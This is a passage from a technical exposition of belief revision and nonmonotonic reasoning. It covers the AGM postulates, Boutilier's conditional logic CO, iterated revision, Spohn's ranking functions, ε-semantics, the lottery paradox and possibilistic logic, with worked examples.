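| 3 | Every new belief follows from the old beliefs together with α | If α is true at some of the most plausible worlds, those are the best α-worlds |
| 4 | If α is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all | As for 3 |
| 5 | The new beliefs are inconsistent only if α is a contradiction | CO* has a world for every consistent α |
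| 6 | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same new beliefs | They have the same best worlds |
| 7 | Whatever the agent would believe on learning α ∧ β follows from β and what it believes on learning α | If β is true at some of the best α-worlds, those are the best worlds for α ∧ β |
| 8 | If β is consistent with what the agent believes on learning α, it would keep all those beliefs on learning α ∧ β | As for 7 |

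Postulates 3 and 7 hold trivially when there is a conflict, because everything follows from a contradiction.

If we write "the agent would believe γ on learning α" as α ⇒ γ, postulates 7 and 8 become two familiar rules for defaults, S and Rational Monotony respectively. Stalnaker's example of the three composers is therefore an objection to postulate 8 as well as to Rational Monotony.

The postulates are also weaker than the slogan of minimal change suggests. In *Sequences of Revisions*, Boutilier (1992) describes what he calls paranoid revision, which satisfies all eight postulates. Its model has only two levels, one for the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs and one for all the rest. When a paranoid agent learns something that contradicts its beliefs, it is left believing only the consequences of the new information. For example, an agent that believed ¬s ∧ (a ↔ e) and then learned s would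 believe s and have no opinion about a or e.

### Revision as a conditional

Stalnaker's version of the Ramsey test is to add the antecedent to one's beliefs, make whatever changes consistency requires, and check whether one then believes the consequent. Under O(KB), α ⇒ β expresses the result of this test, because the best α-worlds represent the agent's beliefs after it learns α. So the conditional keeps its definition, but its reading changes from "if α, normally β" to "after revising KB by α, the agent believes β".

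When the agent in the five-world model learns s, it moves to the world (a, s, ¬e). It gives up ¬s and a → e, but keeps e → a and s → ¬e. If it had learned a instead, it would have kept all its beliefs and added e, because a is true at one of the level 0 worlds.

Boutilier proves two theorems connecting such models with the postulates. Both concern CO*-models whose most plausible worlds are exactly the worlds where all of a belief set K is true. The first theorem is that revising K in this way with any of these models satisfies all eight postulates. The second is that, for every revision function that satisfies the postulates and every K, one of these models gives the same results.

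Adam Grove had reached a similar result in 1988 by ordering worlds around those that fit the agent's beliefs, though his models require best worlds and Boutilier's do not. If there are finitely many basic sentences, we can recover the order from the agent's revisions. For any two worlds, some sentence is true at those two and nowhere else. If the agent's beliefs after learning this sentence would fit only one of the two worlds, that world is more plausible, and if they would fit both, the worlds are equally plausible. Postulates 7 and 8 guarantee that these comparisons are transitive.

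The theorems do not make O(KB) redundant. If an agent believes only e, then by postulate 4 it would still believe e on learning a, and O(e) implies a ⇒ e. Be does not imply a ⇒ e, because an agent that believes e may also believe ¬a and expect adults to be unemployed. O(e) also implies ¬(a ⇒ s), since nothing in the agent's beliefs connects being an adult with graduate school.

O(KB) fixes only the lowest level of the ranking, and the answers to many queries depend on the other levels. For example, from O(¬s ∧ (a ↔ e)) alone, we can derive neither s ⇒ ¬e nor its negation, so the answer to "would a graduate student be unemployed?" is "unknown". Boutilier therefore adds premises that constrain the other levels.

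In one of Boutilier's examples, a database KB contains the fact that Derek chairs the computer science department and the rule C that a department can have only one chair. The agent then learns that Ken or Maria is the chair. This contradicts KB, so the agent may give up any part of it, including C. Writing the rule as [all]C protects it, but then any report of a department with two chairs makes the agent's beliefs inconsistent. Boutilier compromises with [all](C → □C), which makes every world where C is true more plausible than every world where it is false. The agent then keeps C whenever the new information is consistent with it, and in this example concludes that exactly one of Ken and Maria is the chair.

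### Entrenchment and the priority of defaults

Gärdenfors also described revision in terms of entrenchment, the order in which an agent would give up its beliefs. He proposed five postulates:

1. Entrenchment is transitive.
2. If α implies β, then β is at least as entrenched as α, because one cannot give up β and keep α.
3. If the agent believes α and β, then α ∧ β is at least as entrenched as one of them. To give up the conjunction, it is enough to give up the less entrenched part.
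4. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, the least entrenched sentences are exactly those it does not believe.
5. Only tautologies have the highest entrenchment.

Boutilier proves that the entrenchment orders of CO*-models are exactly the orders that satisfy these postulates. A CO-model can violate the fifth postulate, as the five-world model does by making s → a impossible to give up.

We can also read revisions directly from entrenchment. Boutilier uses Gärdenfors's rule that an agent who learns α believes β exactly when α → β is more entrenched than α → ¬β. In the five-world model, s → e is first false at level 1 and s → ¬e at level 2, so s → ¬e is more entrenched, and an agent who learns s believes ¬e.

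An agent may also give up a belief without accepting its negation. Boutilier and Becher cite the Harper identity, by which an agent that gives up ¬s keeps the current beliefs that it would still hold after learning s. In the example, the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs are then the two level 0 worlds and (a, s, ¬e). The agent still believes s → ¬e, but no longer believes a → e.

Default reasoning fits the same pattern if we treat defaults as expectations. The expectations a → e, s → a and s → ¬e together imply ¬s, so to draw conclusions about a graduate student we must revise these expectations by s. The AGM postulates do not determine which expectation to give up, but the ranking of worlds in System Z does. Boutilier proves that revising the expectations with the entrenchment order derived from this ranking gives exactly the conclusions of System Z. The priority of a default α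 ⇒ β is therefore the entrenchment of α → β, which we can measure by the rank of its negation, α ∧ ¬β.

The rank that System Z gives to the default itself might seem simpler to use, but it can order the defaults differently from the negation's rank. The two orders agree in most textbook examples, because the negation's rank is one higher than the default's. Boutilier's counterexample has four defaults, but three are enough. Let c mean "this person lives in a city".

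| Default | Rank of the default | Rank of the negated material conditional |
|---|---|---|
| a ⇒ e | 0 | 1 |
| (a ∧ s) ⇒ ¬e | 1 | 2 |
| c ⇒ ¬(a ∧ s ∧ e) | 0 | 2 |

The third default is that people in cities are normally not employed adult graduate students. It has rank 0 because a child in a city verifies it without falsifying any default. If ranks were priorities, we would have to give up the third default before the second. But (a ∧ s) → ¬e implies c → ¬(a ∧ s ∧ e), so any world that falsifies the third default also falsifies the second. We therefore cannot give up the third default and keep the second, and this order violates the second postulate for entrenchment. The last column correctly gives both defaults the same priority.

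### The triviality theorem

So far, revision has concerned only factual beliefs. If agents also believe conditionals, the Ramsey test becomes the principle that an agent believes "if α, then β" exactly when it would believe β on learning α. In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that this principle is incompatible with the AGM postulates, except in trivial cases.

Suppose that exactly one of Ann, Berta and Clara won a race. Three people know this, and each has one further piece of information.

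- Dora has learned that Ann or Berta won. If she learned that Berta or Clara won, she would keep her belief by postulate 4 and conclude that Berta won. By the Ramsey test, she believes "if Berta or Clara won, Berta won".
- Emil has learned that Ann or Clara won. By the same reasoning, he believes "if Berta or Clara won, Clara won".
- Frida has learned that Ann won.

By postulates 3 and 4, each person's beliefs are the consequences of the shared background and the new information. Since "Ann won" implies what Dora and Emil have learned, Frida must believe everything they believe, including both conditionals. So if she learned that Berta or Clara won, she would have to believe that both did. This contradicts postulate 5, because the new information is consistent. The same argument works whenever a belief set leaves open three mutually exclusive possibilities.

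Boutilier replies that postulate 4 cannot be correct for belief sets that contain conditionals. Someone who thinks the three runners are equally likely to have won denies the conditional "if Berta or Clara won, Berta won". If she learns that Clara lost, she should give up this denial and accept the conditional, even though the news is consistent with everything she believed about the race. Postulate 4 would require her to keep the denial.

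In CO, an agent that learns any new fact must give up a belief. By axiom 5, an agent that does not believe α believes ¬Bα, and it must give up this belief when it comes to believe α. So one consistent agent can never have all of another's beliefs plus others. Frida shares Dora's factual beliefs but not her conditional ones, and the contradiction does not arise. Postulate 4 still holds for factual beliefs. Postulate 2 also needs a restriction, since no agent can come to believe a Moorean sentence such as a ∧ ¬Ba.

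Gärdenfors tentatively preferred to keep postulate 4 and give up the Ramsey test. Isaac Levi proposed a third solution. He kept the test as a criterion for when to accept a conditional but denied that conditionals are true or false. Belief sets then contain only factual sentences, so all eight postulates can be kept and Frida has no conditional beliefs to inherit.

Levi's position is closer to Boutilier's than it seems. In CO a conditional has the same truth value at every world of a model, so it describes the agent's ranking of worlds, not the race in the runner example. Levi and Boutilier disagree about whether an agent has beliefs about its own ranking. Boutilier's answer lets us deny conditionals and combine them with other sentences, as a knowledge base with negated defaults requires. It also means making an exception to postulate 4, but the runner example gives a good reason for the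 exception that does not depend on the theorem.

### Revising more than once

After an agent learns α, the best α-worlds become the most plausible worlds. The AGM postulates barely constrain the order of the remaining worlds, although the next revision may depend on it. We also cannot find the new order by evaluating conditionals at the best α-worlds, because each conditional has the same truth value at every world and still describes the old ranking.

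Boutilier's natural revision makes the most plausible α-worlds the most plausible worlds overall and keeps the old order among the rest. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed, makes every α-world more plausible than every ¬α-world and keeps the old order within each group. When the agent in the five-world model learns s, the two methods give different rankings.

| Level | Natural revision by s | Lexicographic revision by s |
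|---|---|---|
| 0 | (a, s, ¬e) | (a, s, ¬e) |
| 1 | (a, ¬s, e), (¬a, ¬s, ¬e) | (a, s, e) |
| 2 | (a, ¬s, ¬e) | (a, ¬s, e), (¬a, ¬s, ¬e) |
| 3 | (a, s, e) | (a, ¬s, ¬e) |

The agent's factual beliefs are the same in both rankings. Suppose it then learns e. After natural revision, the best e-world is (a, ¬s, e), so the agent decides that the person is not a graduate student after all. After lexicographic revision, the best e-world is (a, s, e), so the agent accepts both reports.

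Boutilier defends natural revision by proving that it preserves as many conditional beliefs as the AGM postulates allow. If the agent rejects β after learning α, then learning α does not change whether β ⇒ γ is true. In the example, the agent rejects e after learning s, so it keeps e ⇒ ¬s and therefore gives up s when it later learns e. If β is consistent with the new beliefs, the postulates require β ⇒ γ to be true afterwards exactly when (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ was true before. Learning s therefore replaces a ⇒ e with a ⇒ ¬e.

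It follows that any sequence of natural revisions gives the same factual beliefs as some single revision of the original ranking. If each new sentence is consistent with the agent's beliefs at that point, the single revision can be by the conjunction of the new sentences. If the agent learns s and e, in either order, its factual beliefs are the same as if it had learned only the second. Boutilier, in *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, uses such reductions to interpret nested conditionals like "if α, then if β, then γ" without constructing the intermediate rankings.

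The loss of earlier information can be hard to defend. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl describe an animal that looks like a bird. We see that it is red, and an expert then tells us that it is not a bird. We should still think it is red. Suppose we initially considered red and other colours equally plausible, both for birds and for other animals. When we see the colour, natural revision moves only the worlds with a red bird to the bottom. Red and other colours remain tied among the worlds without a bird, so after hearing from the expert we have no opinion about the colour. With lexicographic revision, we still believe that the animal is red.

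*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) explains the difference by interpreting natural revision as accepting new information only under current conditions, a restriction that lexicographic revision lacks. If the information contradicts the agent's beliefs, these conditions extend to less and less plausible situations until the information becomes possible. In the five-world model, s first becomes possible at level 1, so learning s does not change the rank of the employed student on level 2 relative to the worlds without students.

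But the restriction is sometimes sensible. In the CO*-model with the three missing worlds on level 3, suppose the agent learns first that the person is a graduate student and then that the person is not an adult. After lexicographic revision, it believes that the person is a child at graduate school. After natural revision, it believes that the person is a child who is not at graduate school, and treats the first report as a mistake. Which response is better depends on how reliable the two reports are, and neither the ranking nor the learned sentences contain that information.

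In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern rank entire courses of events, including the agent's observations, before the agent learns anything. Each observation then rules out some courses of events and leaves the order of the rest unchanged, so the initial ranking determines all later beliefs. To obtain AGM revision in this framework, they have to assume that the basic sentences do not change their truth value over time, and that observing α tells the agent nothing except that α should be believed. The second assumption is often false. For example, someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston may also learn that Nepal has cable television.

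## Numerical scales and the lottery paradox

Possibility theory attaches numbers to a plausibility ranking, but so far any other numbers in the same order would have served as well. The actual values matter when we subtract one degree from another or compare a degree with a fixed threshold. Picking the larger of two degrees requires only their order.

### What the order settles by itself

Boutilier gives six postulates for the comparison "α is at least as necessary as β", written α ≥ β:

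1. α ≥ α.
2. α ≥ β or β ≥ α.
3. If α ≥ β and β ≥ γ, then α ≥ γ.
4. A tautology is strictly more necessary than a contradiction.
5. A tautology is at least as necessary as any other sentence.
6. If β ≥ γ, then α ∧ β ≥ α ∧ γ.

The minimum law for necessity follows mainly from the sixth postulate, which allows the same formula to be conjoined to both sides of a comparison. Suppose α ≥ β. Conjoining β to both sides gives α ∧ β ≥ β. By the fifth postulate ⊤ ≥ α, and conjoining β to both sides gives β ≥ α ∧ β. A conjunction is therefore exactly as necessary as its less necessary part, which is the law N(α ∧ β) = min(N(α), N(β)) stated without numbers.

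Boutilier proves that the entrenchment order of every CO-model satisfies all six postulates, and that every order satisfying them is the entrenchment order of some CO-model. The second result is easy to prove with finitely many basic sentences, because each world then has a sentence true only there. We order the worlds by comparing these sentences, and leave out any world whose sentence is no more possible than a contradiction. Didier Dubois had already shown in 1986 that, in the finite case, necessity measures produce exactly these orders, so their numerical degrees serve only to label the levels of an order.

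Probability does not reduce to an order of this kind, because it violates the sixth postulate. In terms of possibility, the postulate means that if β is at least as possible as γ, then α ∨ β is at least as possible as α ∨ γ. When we roll a fair die, "1, 2 or 3" has probability 3/6 and "4 or 5" has probability 2/6. If we join "1, 2 or 3" to each with "or", the first stays at 3/6 but the second rises to 5/6.

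Fariñas del Cerro and Herzig (1991), in *A modal analysis of possibility theory*, proved that the logic of qualitative possibility is VN, a logic Lewis had devised for counterfactuals. The N stands for normality, which corresponds to the fourth postulate. Their language has a connective for "at least as possible as". They also proposed a version with one-place operators, but it needs infinitely many, one for each degree, whereas CO needs only □ and □⁻.

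### Ranks and the distances between them

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, introduced in the 1980s, use a scale on which the distances between ranks matter. A ranking function κ assigns each world a whole number, or ∞ if the world is impossible, and at least one world has rank 0. As in System Z, a sentence's rank is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) explains that these ranks are called negative because they grade disbelief, not because the numbers are below zero. "Disbelief" here has its everyday sense, not Boutilier's.

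The positive rank of α is κ(¬α), which measures the entrenchment of α. Subtracting κ(α) from it gives a two-sided rank that is above zero for beliefs, below zero for rejected sentences and zero for indeterminate ones. With the levels of the five-world model as ranks, s → ¬e has a two-sided rank of 2, a has 0 and s has −1.

Subtraction also gives conditional ranks, κ(β | α) = κ(α ∧ β) − κ(α), which lead to a method of revision. An agent who learns α with firmness n shifts the α-worlds down together until the best of them has rank 0, and shifts the ¬α-worlds together until the best has rank n. The firmness can represent how reliable a report is, which neither natural nor lexicographic revision takes into account.

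The next table shows two rankings that put the five worlds in the same order but differ in the rank of the employed student. In both cases the agent learns s with firmness 1.

| World | First ranking | After learning s | Second ranking | After learning s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, ¬s, e) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (¬a, ¬s, ¬e) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a, s, ¬e) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, ¬s, ¬e) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
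| (a, s, e) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the agent then learns e. Under the first ranking, the two e-worlds tie at rank 1, so the agent no longer has an opinion about whether the person is a student. Under the second, the best e-world is (a, ¬s, e), so the agent concludes that the person is not a student. If the first report had firmness 2, an agent with the first ranking would accept both reports. No CO formula can distinguish the two initial rankings, so the difference in the agent's final beliefs comes from the numbers.

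Much work on defaults does not use this extra information. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* requires every rank below an occupied finite rank to be occupied. This excludes the second ranking, and the numbers again only label positions in the order.

In their 2025 survey *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, Dubois and Prade contrast Spohn's use of addition with their own use of only maximum and minimum. They also maintain that ranking functions have no logical side, because these functions have no counterpart to the weighted modus ponens of possibilistic logic: if N(p) ≥ x and N(p → q) ≥ y, then N(q) ≥ min(x, y). This seems too strong, because positive ranks obey the same rule, since every ¬q-world is either a ¬p-world or a world where p is true and q is false.

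### Defaults as probabilities close to 1

Ernest Adams and later Judea Pearl interpreted "if α, normally β" as meaning that the probability of β given α is extremely high. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 violates Cut and Cautious Monotony, so ε-semantics uses an infinite sequence of probability distributions instead. The default α ⇒ β holds in a sequence if the probability of β given α approaches 1, where this probability counts as 1 whenever α has probability 0. A list of defaults ε-entails another default if every sequence that satisfies the list also satisfies that default.

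We can turn the five-world model into such a sequence by giving each world at level *k* a weight of εᵏ and dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. With ε = 0.01, the probability of *e* given *a* is about 0.98, and the probability of ¬*e* given *s* is about 0.99. Both approach 1 as ε shrinks, while the probability of *a* given *s* is 1 for every ε. The probability that the person is a student is about 0.005 and approaches 0.

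The And rule holds because we combine only finitely many defaults at a time. If β and γ each fail in at most 1% of α-cases, then β ∧ γ fails in at most 2% of them. As the individual bounds shrink to zero, so does their sum.

A default is simple if its antecedent is satisfiable and neither its antecedent nor its consequent contains modal operators. Boutilier proves that a finite list of simple defaults has the same consequences in CO as in ε-semantics. Adams had constructed a ranking of worlds by order of magnitude of probability to test whether a list is consistent. Boutilier observes that this ranking is a simple CO-model if we read it as a ranking by plausibility.

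The agreement ends when we allow negated defaults. Let u, w and v be three worlds where α is true, with γ true at u and w, and β true at w and v. For odd n, the n-th distribution gives u and w probability 1/2 each. For even n, it gives v probability 1/n and u the rest. The probability of γ given α approaches 1, so α ⇒ γ holds. The probability of ¬β given α is 1/2 for every odd n, so α ⇒ ¬β does not hold. But the probability of γ given α ∧ β alternates between 1 and 0, so (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ does not hold either, which violates Rational Monotony. The rule holds again if we require all the relevant probabilities to converge.

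ε-semantics makes each level negligible compared with the one below it, but it doesn't compare worlds at the same level. In *The Probability of a Possibility*, Boutilier gives every world an ordinary weight as well as a degree of possibility, and calculates the probability of β given α from the weights of the best α-worlds alone. Suppose the employed adult has four times the weight of the child. The probability of a is then 0.8, although a is indeterminate. If the unemployed student has a third of the weight of the other jobless adult, the probability of s given a ∧ ¬e is 0.25. Standard conditional probability is undefined here, because a ∧ ¬e is false at every level 0 world and has probability 0.

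### Why the same rules keep appearing

Possibility measures, ranking functions, partial orders of worlds and ε-semantics all yield the rules of system P for lists of defaults. Pearl found it remarkable that "two totally different interpretations of defaults yield identical sets of conclusions". Friedman and Halpern say in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* that this agreement is almost inevitable.

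A plausibility measure assigns each set of worlds a value from a partially ordered collection. The empty set has the lowest value and the set of all worlds has the highest. The only other requirement is that a set be at least as plausible as each of its subsets. As in CO, α ⇒ β holds if the (α ∧ β)-worlds are strictly more plausible than the (α ∧ ¬β)-worlds, or if the α-worlds have the lowest value.

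Probability is one such measure, and with it α ⇒ β means that the probability of β given α is above 1/2. Reflexivity, Left Logical Equivalence and Right Weakening hold for every plausibility measure. The other three rules of system P require a further condition, in which A, B and C are sets with no worlds in common:

- If A ∪ B is more plausible than C, and A ∪ C is more plausible than B, then A is more plausible than B ∪ C.

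This condition is the And rule stated in terms of sets. Let A contain the α-worlds where β and γ are both true, B those where only β is true, and C those where only γ is true. If there are no other α-worlds, the two premises amount to α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, and the conclusion to α ⇒ (β ∧ γ). The condition also yields Cautious Monotony and nearly all of Or. The rest of Or requires only that the union of two sets with the lowest value also has the lowest value. System P is sound for a class of plausibility measures exactly when every measure in the class satisfies both conditions.

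The key condition is easy to check in a CO-model with best worlds. If A ∪ B beats C, none of the best worlds in A ∪ B ∪ C are in C. If A ∪ C also beats B, none of them are in B either, so they must all be in A.

Probability can violate the condition when there are three outcomes. Suppose Ann, Berta and Clara are equally likely to have won a race. "Ann or Berta" is more probable than "Clara" (2/3 against 1/3), and "Ann or Clara" is likewise more probable than "Berta", but "Ann" is less probable than "Berta or Clara". On this reading we would believe that Clara lost and that Berta lost without believing that Ann won. Cautious Monotony fails too. If we learn that Berta lost, as we expected, the probability that Clara lost drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and we have to give up the belief that Clara lost.

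Some probability distributions satisfy the condition. Dubois and Prade call a distribution "big-stepped" if each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined. They report that such distributions give the same account of defaults as possibility theory.

System P is complete for a class of measures only if the class contains enough different measures. Friedman and Halpern call a class rich if, for any list of mutually exclusive sentences, some measure in the class makes each sentence strictly more plausible than the next and gives the last one the lowest value. When a class satisfies the soundness conditions, system P captures all its inferences from finite lists of defaults exactly when the class is rich. CO-models are rich, because we can rank one world for each sentence in strict order and leave out the world for the last. In CO*-models no satisfiable sentence can have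 the lowest value, so they are not rich. A default such as "graduate students normally satisfy a contradiction", which excludes graduate students altogether, is false in every CO*-model, so any conclusion follows from it.

The theorem also explains why System Z and its rivals had to select particular rankings. Inferring only what holds in every model of a rich class yields no conclusions beyond those of system P. The alternative is to use a class that is not rich, such as one where p is always irrelevant to q, so that ⊤ ⇒ q implies p ⇒ q.

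### A hundred tickets

The Lockean thesis is the view that we should believe whatever is sufficiently probable. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, published in 1961, shows a problem with this view. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and an agent believes every sentence with a probability of at least 0.95.

Each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing, so the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. If it also believes the conjunctions of its beliefs, it believes that all 100 tickets will lose, even though one is certain to win. By probability alone, the conjunction stops being a belief at the sixth ticket. The probability that tickets 1 to 5 will all lose is exactly 0.95, which is still enough for belief, but adding ticket 6 lowers it to 0.94, which is not.

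Raising the threshold does not solve the problem in general. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, determine exactly when Lockean beliefs are closed under conjunction, assuming finitely many worlds, each with positive probability. For one of the agent's least probable beliefs, ψ, each ψ-world must be more probable than all the ¬ψ-worlds together. An agent whose beliefs leave n worlds open must therefore give those worlds a total probability above n/(n + 1). With 100 equally likely tickets, the threshold must be above 0.99, and then the agent believes only what is certain. With 1,000 tickets, it must be above 0.999.

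Changing the threshold also changes the logic. *Probabilistic consequence relations* (2024) proves that if arguments may have several conclusions or none, any two different thresholds each validate some arguments that the other does not. In a lottery with a hundred tickets, for example, "exactly one ticket wins" and the hundred sentences "ticket n loses" can all have a probability of at least 0.95, but they cannot all have at least 0.995. Conversely, among any hundred mutually exclusive sentences, at least one has a negation with a probability of at least 0.99. At least one negation therefore always reaches 0.95, but sometimes none reaches 0.995.

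In CO, if the agent considers all 100 tickets equally plausible winners, there are 100 worlds at level 0, and the agent doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. With Boutilier's weights, the agent can still give each ticket a 0.99 probability of losing. CO thus avoids the paradox because a high probability isn't enough for belief. "Ticket n normally loses" can't hold for all 100 tickets in either CO or ε-semantics. In ε-semantics, each ticket's chance of winning would have to approach zero, so the chance that any ticket wins would also approach zero, even though one must win.

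### Conjunction, the threshold or the rules

Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up closure under conjunction. David Makinson's paradox of the preface supports this choice. An author may have good reason to believe each sentence of a long book and also that the book contains a mistake. On Kyburg's view, an agent still believes whatever follows from any single belief, since a consequence is at least as probable as its premise. But belief is no longer truth at every world in some set, and axiom K fails.

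The drawback is that we can no longer reason freely from several beliefs at once. If two premises each have a probability of 0.95, a conclusion drawn from both is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.90, so we would have to recalculate the probability at every step. Boutilier gives this as a reason for having full beliefs. Logical rules apply whatever else we know, and this convenience may justify having to revise a belief occasionally.

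Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps conjunction and gives up the fixed threshold. Under its central definition, as stated in Mierzewski's *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), a set of worlds X is stable for a number t if X has a probability above t given any evidence of positive probability that is compatible with X. X's probability falls furthest when the evidence leaves only the least probable world in X and all the worlds outside X. For t = 1/2, X is therefore stable exactly when each of its worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside X together, which is the condition Flaminio and colleagues found.

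Suppose Ann has won with probability 0.6, Berta with 0.3 and Clara with 0.1. The stable sets are {Ann}, {Ann, Berta} and the set of all three. Leitgeb's later theory, the Humean thesis, lets the agent base its beliefs on any of these sets, which amounts to choosing a threshold of 0.6, 0.9 or 1. The earlier stability rule selects the smallest stable set, so the agent believes that Ann won. In the lottery, the only stable set contains all 100 tickets, so the agent does not believe of any particular ticket that it will lose.

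Stability makes belief depend on which possibilities we distinguish. If we combine the race with an unrelated draw among 100 tickets, "Ann won with ticket 1 drawn" has a probability of 0.006, far less than the 0.4 for "Ann lost". The belief that Ann won disappears, although the probability that she won is still 0.6. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context, but this is a serious drawback if agents often face fine distinctions.

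The stability rule also handles new evidence differently from CO. It is designed so that the agent reaches the same beliefs whether it updates its probabilities and then reads off its beliefs, or revises its beliefs directly. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin showed that, under plausible assumptions, no revision policy that satisfies the AGM postulates can match conditional probability in this way. Mierzewski shows that stable revision violates those postulates and that no plausibility order of worlds can represent it.

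For example, suppose a parcel is coming from one of two equally likely depots and has a 0.6 chance of arriving today from either. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the only stable set contains all four. The agent therefore has no opinion about whether the parcel will arrive today. If it learns that the parcel is coming from the first depot, two worlds are left, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and it now believes that the parcel will arrive today. The same happens if it learns that the parcel is coming from the second depot. This violates the third AGM postulate, because the new belief does not follow from the old beliefs and the new information. It also violates the Or rule, because the agent would believe that the parcel will arrive today given either depot, but does not believe it when it only knows that the parcel is coming from one of the two.

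James Hawthorne and David Makinson worked out which rules remain if we keep a fixed threshold. Alongside Reflexivity, Left Logical Equivalence and Right Weakening, they accept weaker forms of the other three rules of system P, which hold at every threshold:

- From α ⇒ (β ∧ γ), infer (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ. Restricting attention to the β-cases removes only cases where β ∧ γ is false, so the proportion of γ-cases cannot fall below the threshold.
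- From (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ and (α ∧ ¬β) ⇒ γ, infer α ⇒ γ. The probability of γ given α is an average of the two conditional probabilities.
- From α ⇒ β and (α ∧ ¬γ) ⇒ γ, infer α ⇒ (β ∧ γ). The second premise can be true only if α ∧ ¬γ has probability 0, so γ is certain given α.

This is more an account of the logic we are left with if we follow Kyburg than a third way out of the paradox. We may combine an uncertain conclusion with a certain one, but not with another uncertain one. The second rule gives the right answer about the parcel, where stability fails.

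| View of belief | Each ticket will lose | And | Two exclusive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 0.95 | believed | fails | holds |
| Stability rule | not believed | holds | fails |
| CO with equally plausible tickets | not believed | holds | holds |

CO has the best logic of the three because it ignores how many worlds support a conclusion. That is acceptable for working out what follows from a set of accepted premises, but we need the probabilities to decide whether to buy a lottery ticket.

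### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

The And rule combines only finitely many defaults, so with infinitely many tickets it no longer derives a contradiction from "each ticket normally loses" and "normally some ticket wins". *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited* (Friedman, Halpern and Koller, 2018) uses this lottery to distinguish semantics that agree when the language has no quantifiers. If W(x) means that ticket x wins, the two statements are ∀x(⊤ ⇒ ¬W(x)) and ⊤ ⇒ ∃x W(x).

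Ranking functions cannot satisfy both "each ticket normally loses" and "normally, some ticket wins", and neither can orders in which every non-empty set of worlds has best worlds. In these semantics, if each ticket normally loses, then every ticket loses in all the best worlds, so no ticket wins in any of them. These semantics validate an infinite version of the And rule, which lets us infer "normally, ψ for every x" from "for each x, normally ψ".

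The infinite version of And causes similar trouble in ordinary cases. When Friedman and colleagues apply these semantics to proportions of a population, the rule leads from "for any person y, most people are not married to y" to "most people are not married to anyone".

Possibility measures and orders without best worlds can satisfy both statements only if we make a win for ticket 2 more plausible than one for ticket 1, a win for ticket 3 more plausible still, and so on without end. CO allows such a chain, as in the example of the agent who thinks about the number of stars. But it is a strange description of a fair lottery, where no ticket's win should be more plausible than another's.

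Even this solution fails for a crooked lottery, where ticket 1 is more likely to win than any other ticket but will still normally lose. Suppose a CO-model satisfied this description. Since the agent believes that some ticket wins and that ticket 1 does not, some world t where another ticket x wins is more plausible than every world where ticket 1 wins. Every world where ticket 1 wins then sees t, so a win for x is at least as plausible as a win for ticket 1, which contradicts the description.

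ε-semantics can represent both lotteries. For the fair one, let the n-th distribution give each of the first n tickets a probability of 1/n. The chance of any particular ticket approaches 0, while the chance that some ticket wins is always 1. For the crooked one, give ticket 1 a probability of 1/√n and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 tickets. Its chance also approaches 0, but it becomes overwhelmingly more likely to win than any other single ticket.

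Plausibility measures can also represent both lotteries. For the fair lottery, Friedman and colleagues take one world for each winning ticket and assign 0 to the empty set, 1/2 to every other finite set and 1 to every infinite set. For the crooked lottery, they instead assign 3/4 to finite sets that contain the world where ticket 1 wins. Both measures satisfy the key condition, but neither derives a set's plausibility from its best members. CO does, so it agrees with ε-semantics only in a language without quantifiers.

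### Possibilistic logic today

In basic possibilistic logic, a pair (p, x) means that the necessity of p is at least x. A conclusion is as certain as the weakest premise in its proof, however many premises there are. From (s, 0.6) and (s → a, 0.9) we get (a, 0.6), whereas probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 would guarantee only 0.5. If each of the hundred sentences "ticket n loses" had a necessity of 0.99, their conjunction would too. Someone who is certain that one ticket wins must therefore give a necessity of 0 to at least one of these sentences, and to all of them if the lottery is fair.

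Dubois and Prade report that inference in this logic is about as complex as in classical logic. When a set of pairs is inconsistent, the basic method discards every formula at or below the level where the inconsistency arises. This is the drowning problem again, and the survey describes several ways to recover more conclusions. Another extension keeps the whole list of weights, so it can distinguish a proof with one weak premise from a proof with several equally weak ones.

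Basic possibilistic logic can only conjoin pairs of a formula and a certainty degree. Generalized possibilistic logic can also negate these pairs and join them with "or", so it distinguishes "p is not certain to degree x" from "¬p is certain to degree x", as CO distinguishes ¬Bα from B¬α. *Stable Models in Generalized Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois, Prade and Schockaert, 2012) gives a sound and complete axiomatization of the logic and shows that it is a fragment of a graded version of the modal logic KD. Generalized possibilistic logic uses a finite scale and does not allow nested operators.

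They also show that a third degree can change the logic. Let r stand for "this person is retired". The rule "conclude e unless r is believed" becomes Π(¬r) = 1 → N(e) = 1. If the only degrees are 0 and 1, this rule is equivalent to "conclude r unless e is believed", because N(e) ≠ 1 then means Π(¬e) = 1, and Π(¬r) ≠ 1 means N(r) = 1. If 1/2 is also a degree, the contrapositive means only that r is at least somewhat certain if e is not fully certain. The two rules are then no longer equivalent. Logic programming uses rules of this form and must distinguish between them.

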